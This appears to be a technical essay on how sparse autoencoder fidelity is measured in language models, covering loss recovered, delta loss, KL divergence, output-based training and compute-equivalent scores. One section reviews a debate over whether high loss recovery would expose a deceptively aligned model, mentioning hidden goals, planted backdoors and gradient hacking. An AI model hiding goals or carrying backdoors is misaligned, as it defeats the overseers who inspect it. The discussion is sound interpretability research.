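Zero ablation of the residual stream is a very easy baseline to beat. Gemma-7B chooses among roughly 256,000 tokens, so giving each the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5 nats. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues zero-ablated its residual stream at layers 6, 13 and 20, the loss rose from 2.54 to 16.2, 30.4 and 19.6, much worse than random guessing. With a baseline this poor, almost any model that produces recognisable text scores high. In the running example, a model with a loss of 3.0, one nat worse than the original, would score 91%. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, even though the spliced model was only as good as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

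Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation but argue that mean ablation is easier to justify. An SAE with almost no active latents explains almost nothing, and its score tends towards zero with a mean-ablation baseline but stays positive with a zero-ablation baseline. They kept zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because mean ablation also requires choosing which text to average over.

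They argue that the choice of baseline doesn't affect their conclusions. At a single site, changing the baseline only shifts and stretches the scale, so the SAEs stay in the same order, as they do in the table above. This is a good defence of comparing SAE designs, which was the purpose of their paper, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether 98% is good. They also published the original and ablated losses, so anyone can convert the scores.

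The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* recommends plotting the fraction of the mean-ablation damage that remains, rather than the fraction recovered. The remaining fraction should approach 1 as the number of active latents falls to zero, and the post fits it with a Hill curve, a curve from biology that levels off. A commenter prefers the logarithm of the delta loss. Dictionaries A, B and C are evenly spaced on that scale because each does half the damage of the one before, while a plot of loss recovered squeezes the same improvements into the top of the chart.

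### What researchers report now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team soon moved away from loss recovered. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and used delta loss as their main fidelity metric, with FVU second. They measured both on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text token. He and colleagues (2026) did the same for their Qwen3 SAEs.

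Not every release includes such figures. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers seven models, reports in its account of training that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents (latents that never activate), but it gives no fidelity score there. A low number of dead latents shows that an SAE uses its dictionary, but not that its reconstructions are accurate.

Loss recovered is still common in papers that compare training methods, partly because SAEBench calculates it automatically. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how the scale can hide an improvement. For one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, going from 5 million to 500 million training tokens raised loss recovered from 0.995 to 0.997, so the unrecovered share fell from 0.5% to 0.3%. Since the model and the ablation are the same, the delta loss must have fallen by about 40%, allowing for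 rounding. Some of that reduction may come from a rise in L0 from about 1,700 to 1,924. Readers need to know the size of the reduction to judge whether it justifies using 100 times the data, and the loss recovered scores make it hard to see.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

Loss recovered can exceed 100%, which happens when the spliced model predicts the test text better than the original model does. In the running example, a spliced loss of 1.95 would give a score of 100.5%.

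Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw this with the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. They found that replacing this output with its mean also lowered the loss. Their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and on that text the attention layer apparently made the model's predictions worse. An SAE that failed to reconstruct the harmful part of the output therefore scored better than a perfect SAE would have.

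*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training SAEs on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and between 60 and 120 active per token. Four of the five had full loss recovery, meaning a score of at least 1. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.

Jin and colleagues also calculated a KL score, which has the same form as loss recovered but uses KL divergence:

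$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{SAE}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ablated}}\,\|\,P_{\text{orig}})}$$

This score can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the spliced model's probabilities are identical to the original's. With 100 active latents, the four methods that Jin and colleagues trained five times each averaged between 0.960 and 0.963. So about 4% of the divergence caused by zero ablation remained, even where loss recovered showed no damage. If zero ablation caused a divergence of 10 nats, for instance, the remaining 0.4 nats would be a substantial change in the predictions.

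A score above 100% probably means that the model doesn't fit the test text very well. If its predictions were the best possible for that text, no change to them could lower the average loss. Such a score is therefore not evidence about the quality of the SAE, but it is a good reason to check the data and the code.

Researchers can also reduce the delta loss by changing the model instead of the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) freezes a trained SAE, adds small matrices to the layers around it, and trains them to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. On Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 30% to 55% of the delta loss, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats.

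In those experiments, the researchers adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the latents and reconstructions did not change. The later layers learned to compensate for the reconstruction errors. This is useful if people then run the adapted model, since the dictionary accounts for more of what that model does, but it doesn't make the dictionary a better explanation of the original model.

### Attention, MLP and residual-stream scores

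Loss recovered is especially misleading when the SAEs are at different places in the model. The table shows four of the standard SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.54:

| Site | L0 | Loss after zero ablation | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 46 | 19.59 | 0.350 | 98.0% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 21 | 26.11 | 1.166 | 95.1% |
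| MLP output, layer 20 | 38 | 2.69 | 0.022 | 85.2% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 23 | 2.56 | 0.0055 | 60.8% |

The attention SAE has by far the worst score but raises the loss the least, by about 1/64 as much as the residual-stream SAE. Its score is poor because deleting the attention output at layer 13 altogether raises the loss by only 0.014 nats, so an error of 0.0055 nats is about 39% of the total. Deleting the residual stream at layer 20 raises the loss by 17 nats, so an error of 0.35 nats is only about 2%.

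Scores for MLP outputs at different layers aren't comparable either. Zero-ablating the layer 27 output is catastrophic, while zero-ablating the layer 20 output raises the loss by only 0.15 nats. An SAE at layer 27 therefore scores 95% even though it raises the loss by more than a nat, while one at layer 20 that raises it by a fiftieth as much scores 85%.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting delta loss instead, since it is in the same unit everywhere. Delta loss lets readers compare how much harm each splice does, but it doesn't show which SAE is the better explanation, because a bad reconstruction of an unimportant component raises the loss only slightly. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs had consistently higher delta losses than MLP and attention SAEs, despite roughly equal FVU. They suggest this is because a residual-stream splice affects everything that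 later layers receive. Comparing sites requires both the delta loss and the increase in loss from ablation.

In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that attention SAEs generally did worse on delta loss than residual-stream and MLP SAEs, the opposite of what the Gemma results suggest. They propose that this is because attention outputs depend more on context, so errors in them affect the model's behaviour more. The two teams also took the attention output at slightly different points, Lieberum and colleagues before the layer's final matrix multiplication and He and colleagues after it.

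Delta losses measured at single sites can't be added to get the delta loss for the whole model. Chen and colleagues spliced several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, as researchers would like to do when tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in another. With three SAEs the loss was 3.55 nats. With five it was almost 10, worse than a model that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. Each SAE after the first receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted, so the errors compound. Adapting the model reduced the loss with three SAEs to 2.45.

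### What the average hides

Dictionary C in the running example has a delta loss of 0.05 nats. It might add 0.05 nats to every token, or it might add 10 nats to one token in 200 and nothing to the rest. It scores 99.5% either way, even though an explanation that is slightly wrong everywhere is very different from one that fails completely on a particular kind of input. If the 10-nat failures occurred on only one token in 10,000, they would add 0.001 nats to the average loss and lower the score by about 0.01 percentage points.

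The average also depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss separately on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Their SAEs did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because these are so formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. Someone who uses a Gemma Scope SAE to study how the model handles Finnish can't rely on a delta loss measured mostly on English.

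The evaluation text may also differ from the text the model handles in use. The SAEs from He and colleagues are for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to answer users' requests, but the delta losses were measured on educational web pages. Lieberum and colleagues tested on chat, using 1,024 responses written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned one. The base model's SAEs had a delta loss almost as low, but a somewhat worse FVU.

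Lieberum and colleagues speculate that instruction tuning adds some chat-specific features, which the base model's SAEs miss, but that these features have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, delta loss barely changes when an SAE misses some of the features that distinguish a chat model from a base model. Researchers who study how a model refuses requests or follows instructions may care most about those features.

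A whole skill can disappear in the same way, with little effect on the score. Suppose a multiple-choice question is 200 tokens long, including a one-token answer. The original model has a loss of 0.5 nats on the answer, and splicing reduces it to guessing among four options, which raises that loss to 1.39 nats. Averaged over the 200 tokens, the rise is 0.0044 nats. With the running example's denominator, loss recovered would be 99.96% even though accuracy fell to chance. If the test text contained no exam questions, the score wouldn't change at all.

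### Task accuracy with an SAE spliced in

The obvious remedy is to test the spliced model on a task and count its correct answers. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They used captioned images to train SAEs on the residual stream at five layers. On held-out captions, loss recovered relative to a zero-ablation baseline was fairly competitive with published results for text-only models.

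They then tested the spliced model on three benchmarks of questions about images: MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. When they spliced in the reconstructions only at the image tokens, accuracy dropped slightly. When they did so at every token, accuracy fell to near chance and the model failed to give coherent responses, even though the loss recovered had been respectable.

Rajaram and colleagues blame the difference between the training data, which was mostly captions with simple instructions, and the more complex questions in the benchmarks. That is plausible, and it is another example of the problem of unrepresentative text. Sparsity may also have contributed, since their SAEs averaged only 5 active latents per token, far below the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing.

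The good result for image tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues zeroed the residual stream at all the image tokens, one layer at a time. After layer 12, this had a negligible effect on how coherent the model's descriptions were, and they conclude that the information has moved to the text tokens by then. Three of the five SAEs were at later layers, where even a poor reconstruction of the image tokens might not have lowered accuracy much. This isn't certain, because the experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy, but it shows that task accuracy needs an ablation baseline just as much as loss does.

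Chen and colleagues tested language-only models with an SAE in place on three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In this case, adapting the model to the SAE improved both its loss and its overall performance on the benchmarks.

Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's behavior. The model's answer to a multiple-choice question can stay the same while its probabilities change a great deal, and a benchmark only covers the skills its designers thought to include. Accuracy works best alongside delta loss or KL divergence, on tasks similar to the ones the researcher wants to explain.

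### Would explaining 99.9% of the loss mean understanding the model?

Researchers have debated this on an online forum. One side holds that explaining 99.9% of the loss on the training distribution would be a real achievement, provided that a person can understand the explanation and that it passes a strict test such as causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing swaps internal signals between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the model still performs as well. They argue that someone with such an explanation would probably understand almost everything interesting that the model learned in training.

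Supporters extend the argument to a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well during training only because it is hiding a different goal. In the usual accounts, such a model thinks about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs. That thinking would affect its predictions, so an explanation that left it out couldn't recover 99.9% of the loss.

Critics reply that even 100% wouldn't guarantee that we understand what happens inside the model. At 99.9%, the crucial part might lie in the missing 0.1%. It might also have entered the model outside ordinary training. An attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, or the model could manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Supporters accept these exceptions but still think the percentage is a good way to track progress, because nobody could get close to 99.9% without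 having learned a lot.

The supporters seem right about the kind of explanation they describe, but a spliced SAE isn't that kind. Its score doesn't depend on whether the latents are labelled correctly, and enough active latents would raise that score to 99.9%. The splice also leaves all the model's layers in place, so it tests a description of one activation rather than an account of how the model computes.

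The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. In the running example, 99.9% allows a delta loss of 0.011 nats with the zero-ablation baseline and 0.002 nats with the milder one. Suppose a model reasons about deception on one token in 1,000, and leaving that reasoning out of the explanation raises the loss by 1 nat each time. The average increase is 0.001 nats, so the explanation could still meet the threshold with either baseline. The argument about deceptive models therefore depends on the reasoning being frequent.

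## Why activation error and prediction error disagree

The effect of a reconstruction error on the predictions depends on the error's direction as well as its size. For small errors, a short formula gives that effect.

### From activation error to KL divergence

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error. The later layers turn the activation into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, and the model converts these into probabilities. If $e$ is small, the logits change by about $d = Je$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation.

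If the original model gives token $w$ the probability $p_w$, the spliced model gives it $p_w e^{d_w}$, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln\sum_w p_w e^{d_w} - \sum_w p_w d_w \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(d)$$

The last step drops the terms above second order. KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the earlier example, splicing swapped the probabilities of "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33), which lowers the logit of "all" by 0.288 and raises the logit of "the" by the same amount. The approximation gives 0.0314 nats, and the exact value is 0.0316.

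In matrix form, the same result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top \Sigma J, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

$J$ is the sensitivity of the later layers, and $\Sigma$ is the curvature of the output distribution, or how much a change in the logits matters given the current probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the next token, $\Sigma$ is close to zero and a small error has little effect on the prediction. An error at one token can also affect predictions at later tokens through attention, which the formula covers if $e$ lists the errors at all positions.

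Squared error, $e^\top e$, weights every direction equally. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall* that some directions may not affect the logits at all. Two activations can also be close in Euclidean distance and produce very different predictions, or be far apart and produce similar ones.

Delta loss has an additional term. If the true next token is $t$, the loss at that position changes by about

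$$\Delta L_t \approx -(d_t - \bar{d}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(d)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average logit change, weighted by $p$. The first term can be positive or negative. For small errors it is usually the larger of the two, because halving the error halves the first term but quarters the second. It averages to zero if the text follows the model's own probabilities, which is why delta loss and KL divergence agree for a well-calibrated model.

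*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the KL formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using small changes to activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

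### An example with two directions

Suppose an activation has only two directions. The model uses one of them, the verb direction, to choose between "is" and "are". The activation's value along the verb direction is +1 or −1, equally often, and the model gives the matching verb a probability of 0.9. The other direction has a variance of 100 and no effect on the output. Since the verb direction has a variance of 1, the total variance is 101.

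| Dictionary | Squared error | Variance explained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the verb direction | 1 | 99.0% | 0.37 nats |
| Leaves 10% of the unused direction's variance unexplained | 10 | 90.1% | 0 |

The dictionary with the lower squared error replaces the verb value with its average, zero, so the model no longer favours either verb and gives each a probability of 0.5. The other dictionary has ten times the squared error but doesn't change the model's predictions.

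Training on squared error favours the wrong dictionary, because explaining one more percent of the unused direction's variance lowers the loss as much as capturing the entire verb direction. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied in real models is an extreme case of unequal variance, although models do use that direction.

The example also shows that the approximation fails when the error is too large. For the dictionary that drops the verb direction, it gives a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, but the true value is 0.37. For an error a tenth of the size, it gives 0.0022 nats, close to the true value of 0.0023.

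Variance explained also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Picozzi points out that rescaling an activation's coordinates and adjusting the later weights to compensate leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If we shrink the unused direction tenfold, its variance falls to 1. The dictionary that drops the verb direction now explains only 50% of the variance, while the other explains 95%. This reverses the ranking, but the KL divergences stay the same.

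The two metrics can disagree even when squared errors are equal. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0 can preserve different information. The proof uses a two-dimensional example in which each reconstruction gets a different coordinate wrong. A later computation that reads one coordinate would do better with the reconstruction that gets that coordinate right.

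### The same disagreement in Pythia

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a similar pattern in real models. It compares SAEs with eight active latents per token in the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The SAEs explained 96.1% of the variance in the larger model and 80.7% in the smaller one, but splicing them in raised the larger model's loss by 76.5% and the smaller model's by 66%. The larger model had higher variance explained and a greater relative rise in loss at all six sparsity levels tested, from 8 to 256 active latents.

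The disagreement arises partly because FVU divides squared error by the variance of the activations. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance per token of the smaller model's, but its SAE's squared error was only about four times as large. The larger model's SAE therefore explained a higher fraction of the variance, even though its reconstructions matched the direction of the activations less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.86 for the smaller model.

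However, the comparison between model sizes is weak evidence. The confidence intervals for the two losses overlapped at eight latents, and each SAE had trained on only 10 million tokens, which probably left the larger SAEs more undertrained. The order reversed with 100 million tokens and 32 active latents, where splicing raised the larger model's loss by 8% and the smaller model's by 10%.

A comparison within Pythia-70M keeps model size constant. Training its eight-latent SAE on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million raised variance explained from 80.7% to 86.3% and cut the loss increase caused by splicing from 66% to 33%. Someone who looked only at variance explained would not have guessed that the loss increase had halved.

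### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

SAE errors might be especially harmful if they tend to lie in the directions to which later layers are most sensitive. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small tested this by replacing each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, so that both replacements had the same squared error. In the residual stream, over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

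The experiment showed that the gap did not come from SAEs making activations too short. Nor did it come only from errors adding up across positions, because replacing a single token's activation still gave more than twice the KL divergence at that token. The gap varied a lot between tokens, and many reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random point.

These results seemed to show that SAEs make systematic errors that squared error doesn't detect. But a random direction is a lenient comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a random error of length $\varepsilon$ spreads evenly over all of them. Its expected KL divergence is about

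$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)}{768}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(G)/768$ is the average sensitivity over all directions, including many that the model hardly uses. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and models may be more sensitive in those directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that moving an activation towards another real activation changes GPT-2's output more than moving it in a random direction.

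In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran the experiment with better comparison errors. They took the difference between two real activations, neither of which was the one being replaced, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. They also tried the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Excluding the original activation mattered because moving it towards another activation, as an earlier study had done, also subtracts part of the original, and this subtraction alone has a large effect.

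Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors do more damage than random ones, but most of the gap disappeared with the new comparisons. At layer 6, SAE errors and covariance-matched errors caused nearly the same KL divergence. The two KL divergences were further apart at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

Later papers, including *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* and *The Geometric Wall*, still cite the original result. It remains true as a comparison with random noise, but it is no longer good evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. They seem to be about as harmful as other errors that resemble differences between activations. This is still a poor result for SAEs, because an SAE whose errors fell where they did the least harm would have had less harmful errors than those in the new comparisons.

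### When squared error predicts delta loss

Squared error can still be a useful guide to delta loss. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes at the same place in a model, keeping L0 fixed. Delta loss followed a power law in squared error, and so did KL divergence:

$$\Delta L \approx c \cdot (\text{squared error})^{b}$$

The constants $c$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to the results on logarithmic axes. The local approximation suggests why such a relationship could exist. If a larger dictionary shrinks the errors in all directions by the same factor, $e^\top G e$ falls in proportion to $e^\top e$, and $b$ is 1. If it shrinks the harmful errors faster or slower than the harmless ones, $b$ could differ from 1.

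The relationship between squared error and delta loss holds only when nearly everything else is kept constant. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents had a lower delta loss than other designs with the same squared error. A curve fitted to one design would therefore predict the wrong delta loss for another.

Squared error and delta loss also disagree when a researcher changes the number of active latents after training. Raising that number well above its training value made squared error substantially worse but affected delta loss less.

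Normalised squared error and delta loss showed no clear relationship across layers. In GPT-2 small, normalised squared error fell in the last two layers while delta loss kept rising. The first token in each passage had a lower normalised error than other tokens at most layers, yet replacing its activation with the reconstruction did much more damage. Attention heads at later tokens rely on the first token's massive activation, so even a proportionally small error in it can affect many predictions.

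Some of Gao and colleagues' other scaling laws broke down when the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions in the activation. With 512 active latents in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many latents that were active on a large share of tokens, and squared error became much less sensitive to dictionary size. A researcher can use squared error to choose between similar SAEs during training, but should check delta loss before comparing designs, layers or very different values of L0.

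### Training the SAE on the output

Another option is to train the SAE to preserve the output directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the reconstruction term in the training loss with KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

An end-to-end SAE is trained on how much the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues call ordinary SAEs local. In the example with two directions, end-to-end training would not reward the SAE for reconstructing the unused direction.

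Braun and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small. At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the delta loss of the local ones. Giving the local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. They also studied three SAEs at layer 6 with similar delta losses:

| Training method | L0 | Latents in use | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
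| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed less than half as many active latents as the local one to preserve the predictions equally well. This suggests that local SAEs use many of their latents on variation that matters little to the output. Braun and colleagues found one direction of such variation that the local SAE reconstructed faithfully and the SAE in the last row did not.

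End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in these experiments. The difference can be much larger when researchers train many SAEs at once, because local SAEs can share a stored set of activations while end-to-end SAEs must run the rest of the model at every step.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short period of output training at the end is usually enough. He trained SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned them on 25 million tokens with a mixture of squared error and KL divergence:

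$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

He reset $\alpha$ for every batch to make the two terms equal in size. This cut the delta loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, a run of 500 million tokens with fine-tuning at the end matched or beat a run trained end-to-end throughout at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. It did worse at 20 active latents, where the fine-tuning had not converged.

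Chen and colleagues instead left the SAE fixed and adapted the model around it. Karvonen compared the two approaches and found that fine-tuning the SAE reduced the loss slightly more than adapting all the model's layers, and much more than adapting only those after the SAE. He also found that adding a small correction between the SAE and the rest of the model gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning.

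Karvonen found that combining these methods helped little more than using one alone, so they probably correct much of the same error. That error also seems simple, because restricting the changes in the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2 (two independent directions per change) still gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. This may be because much of the harm from SAE errors comes from a few sensitive directions, though he did not test that explanation.

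### The right output by a different route

A low KL divergence is weaker evidence of fidelity when the SAE was trained to minimize it, because the SAE may have found a vector that makes the later layers produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's.

Suppose the example model has a third direction, along which every real activation is zero. The later layers would respond to this direction exactly as they do to the verb direction. An SAE could drop the verb direction and write the verb value into the third direction. The two errors would cancel in the output, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the SAE's latents would describe a signal that the original model never uses.

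Braun and colleagues raised this concern about their own method, and some of their results support it. The end-to-end SAE in the table had much larger reconstruction errors at every later layer than the local SAE, though their delta losses were almost equal. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which means many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

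Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of end-to-end SAEs beyond their original length. KL divergence stayed low at first, then rose sharply from a length of about 50. For comparison, two layer 6 activations are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training seems to find large errors that later layers are robust to, but only up to a certain length. The end-to-end latents did not affect the output more than local SAE latents did, which is surprising if end-to-end training finds the directions the model relies on most.

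To keep the computation closer to the original, Braun and colleagues added the squared error at all later layers to the training loss. The resulting SAE, shown in the last row of the table, kept most of the gain in sparsity. Its errors at later layers were very similar to the local SAE's, and its latents were stable across seeds. However, because the added term is an ordinary squared error, it also rewards the SAE for preserving variation that the output doesn't depend on.

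Adapting the model is more open to the objection because it changes the later layers. Fine-tuning the SAE leaves those layers unchanged, and keeping squared error in the loss limits how far the reconstruction can drift from the original activations. When Karvonen trained on KL divergence alone, the loss on held-out text was virtually the same as with the mixture, but squared error was much worse, which output metrics alone could not have shown.

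It isn't clear whether output training makes latents easier to understand. Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability when a language model described latents and predicted their activity. Karvonen used a wider set of tests from SAEBench and found that fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout did notably worse on several tests despite similar delta losses. He suggests this may be because end-to-end training cannot shuffle activations from different texts. Alternatively, these SAEs may be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret with current tests.

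Braun and colleagues also consider Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so optimising for that directly makes sense. This is a good argument for the training method, but researchers still need to evaluate the result with something other than the training loss, such as reconstruction error at later layers.

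### Reconstruction losses that account for the output

The local approximation suggests a compromise between the two kinds of training. A researcher could average $G$ over many tokens and use the result, $\bar{G}$, to weight the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\hat{x})^\top \bar{G}\,(x-\hat{x})\big]$$

This is the same as multiplying the activations by the square root of $\bar{G}$ and then training on ordinary squared error. Once $\bar{G}$ is available, the SAE can be trained on stored, shuffled activations without running the rest of the model. In the two-direction example, the unused direction would have a weight of zero.

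Zaher and colleagues identify the mismatch between squared error and the model's predictions but leave an output-based loss to future work. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes a related approach, using the average Jacobian to reshape activations before training, which emphasises the directions to which later layers are most sensitive. Picozzi reports that correcting for output sensitivity improves dictionary learning. He also found that changes to activations based on an averaged $G$ transferred to new prompts, so the average captures something that holds across contexts.

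Averaging can hide important effects, however. A direction might raise a logit in some contexts and lower it in others. These effects can cancel in an average Jacobian, so the direction would look unimportant even if it mattered in every context. They don't cancel in $\bar{G}$, because $G$ depends on the square of the effect. But $\bar{G}$ is still an average, like delta loss, so an SAE trained with $\bar{G}$ could miss a rare behaviour.

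## Equivalent training compute: how much weaker the spliced model is

Few people can judge whether a delta loss of 0.1 nats is small or severe. Loss recovered compares the spliced model with a broken one, but a comparison with a weaker model that still works is more informative. To make that comparison, researchers calculate the compute recovered, which is the compute (arithmetic done in training) an ordinary model needs to reach the spliced model's loss, divided by the compute used to train the original. If the compute recovered is 10%, the spliced model predicts text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the original's compute.

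### From a loss to an amount of compute

The conversion needs a curve of loss against training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, produced the best-known one. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

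$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data.

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, so for any budget $C$ there is a best way to split it between size and data. Under the best split, $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the formula collapses to

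$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-g}, \qquad g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it. Solving for the compute gives $C = (K/(L-E))^{1/g}$. Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss and $\Delta L$ the delta loss. Dividing the compute for the spliced loss by the compute for the original loss cancels $K$:

$$\text{compute recovered} = \left(\frac{L_0 - E}{L_0 + \Delta L - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

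Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants $E = 1.69$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, which make $g$ about 0.154. The model in the running example has a loss of 2.0, so it is 0.31 nats above the floor. Dictionary B raises the loss by 0.1 nats, which leaves $(0.31/0.41)^{6.5}$, or about 16% of the compute. Dictionary A, with a rise of 0.2 nats, leaves 4%, and dictionary C, with 0.05, leaves 38%, although all three scored above 98% on loss recovered.

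The figures are so much lower because the curve of loss against training compute is nearly flat at this point. Halving the training compute raises the loss by only 0.035 nats, so splicing in an SAE must add less than that for the model to retain even half of its equivalent training compute. To retain 99%, the SAE must add less than 0.0005 nats. A spliced model with a loss of 3.0 would score 91% on loss recovered, but it retains less than 0.01% of the equivalent training compute.

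For SAEs at the same place in the same model, compute recovered gives the same ranking as delta loss because it is calculated from delta loss. It also has the same faults, including that it depends on the test text and that averaging hides rare failures.

Equivalent training compute takes the quality of the original model into account when measuring how much a splice weakens it. A loss increase of 0.1 nats leaves the equivalent of 16% of the original training compute if the model started at a loss of 2.0, but 62% if it started at 3.0. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that reducing loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. The significance of a given KL divergence probably also depends on the model. If a splice destroyed most of the circuits in a very large model, the remaining circuits might still get the common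 tokens roughly right, so the same divergence could mean much more destruction in GPT-4 than in GPT-2.

### How much the assumed floor matters

The compute estimate depends heavily on $E$, the loss floor, which nobody can measure directly. If $E$ is 1.80 instead of 1.69, dictionary B keeps 7% of the compute rather than 16%.

There are good reasons to doubt the value 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. The new fit gave $E = 1.8172$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, so $g$ is about 0.178. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

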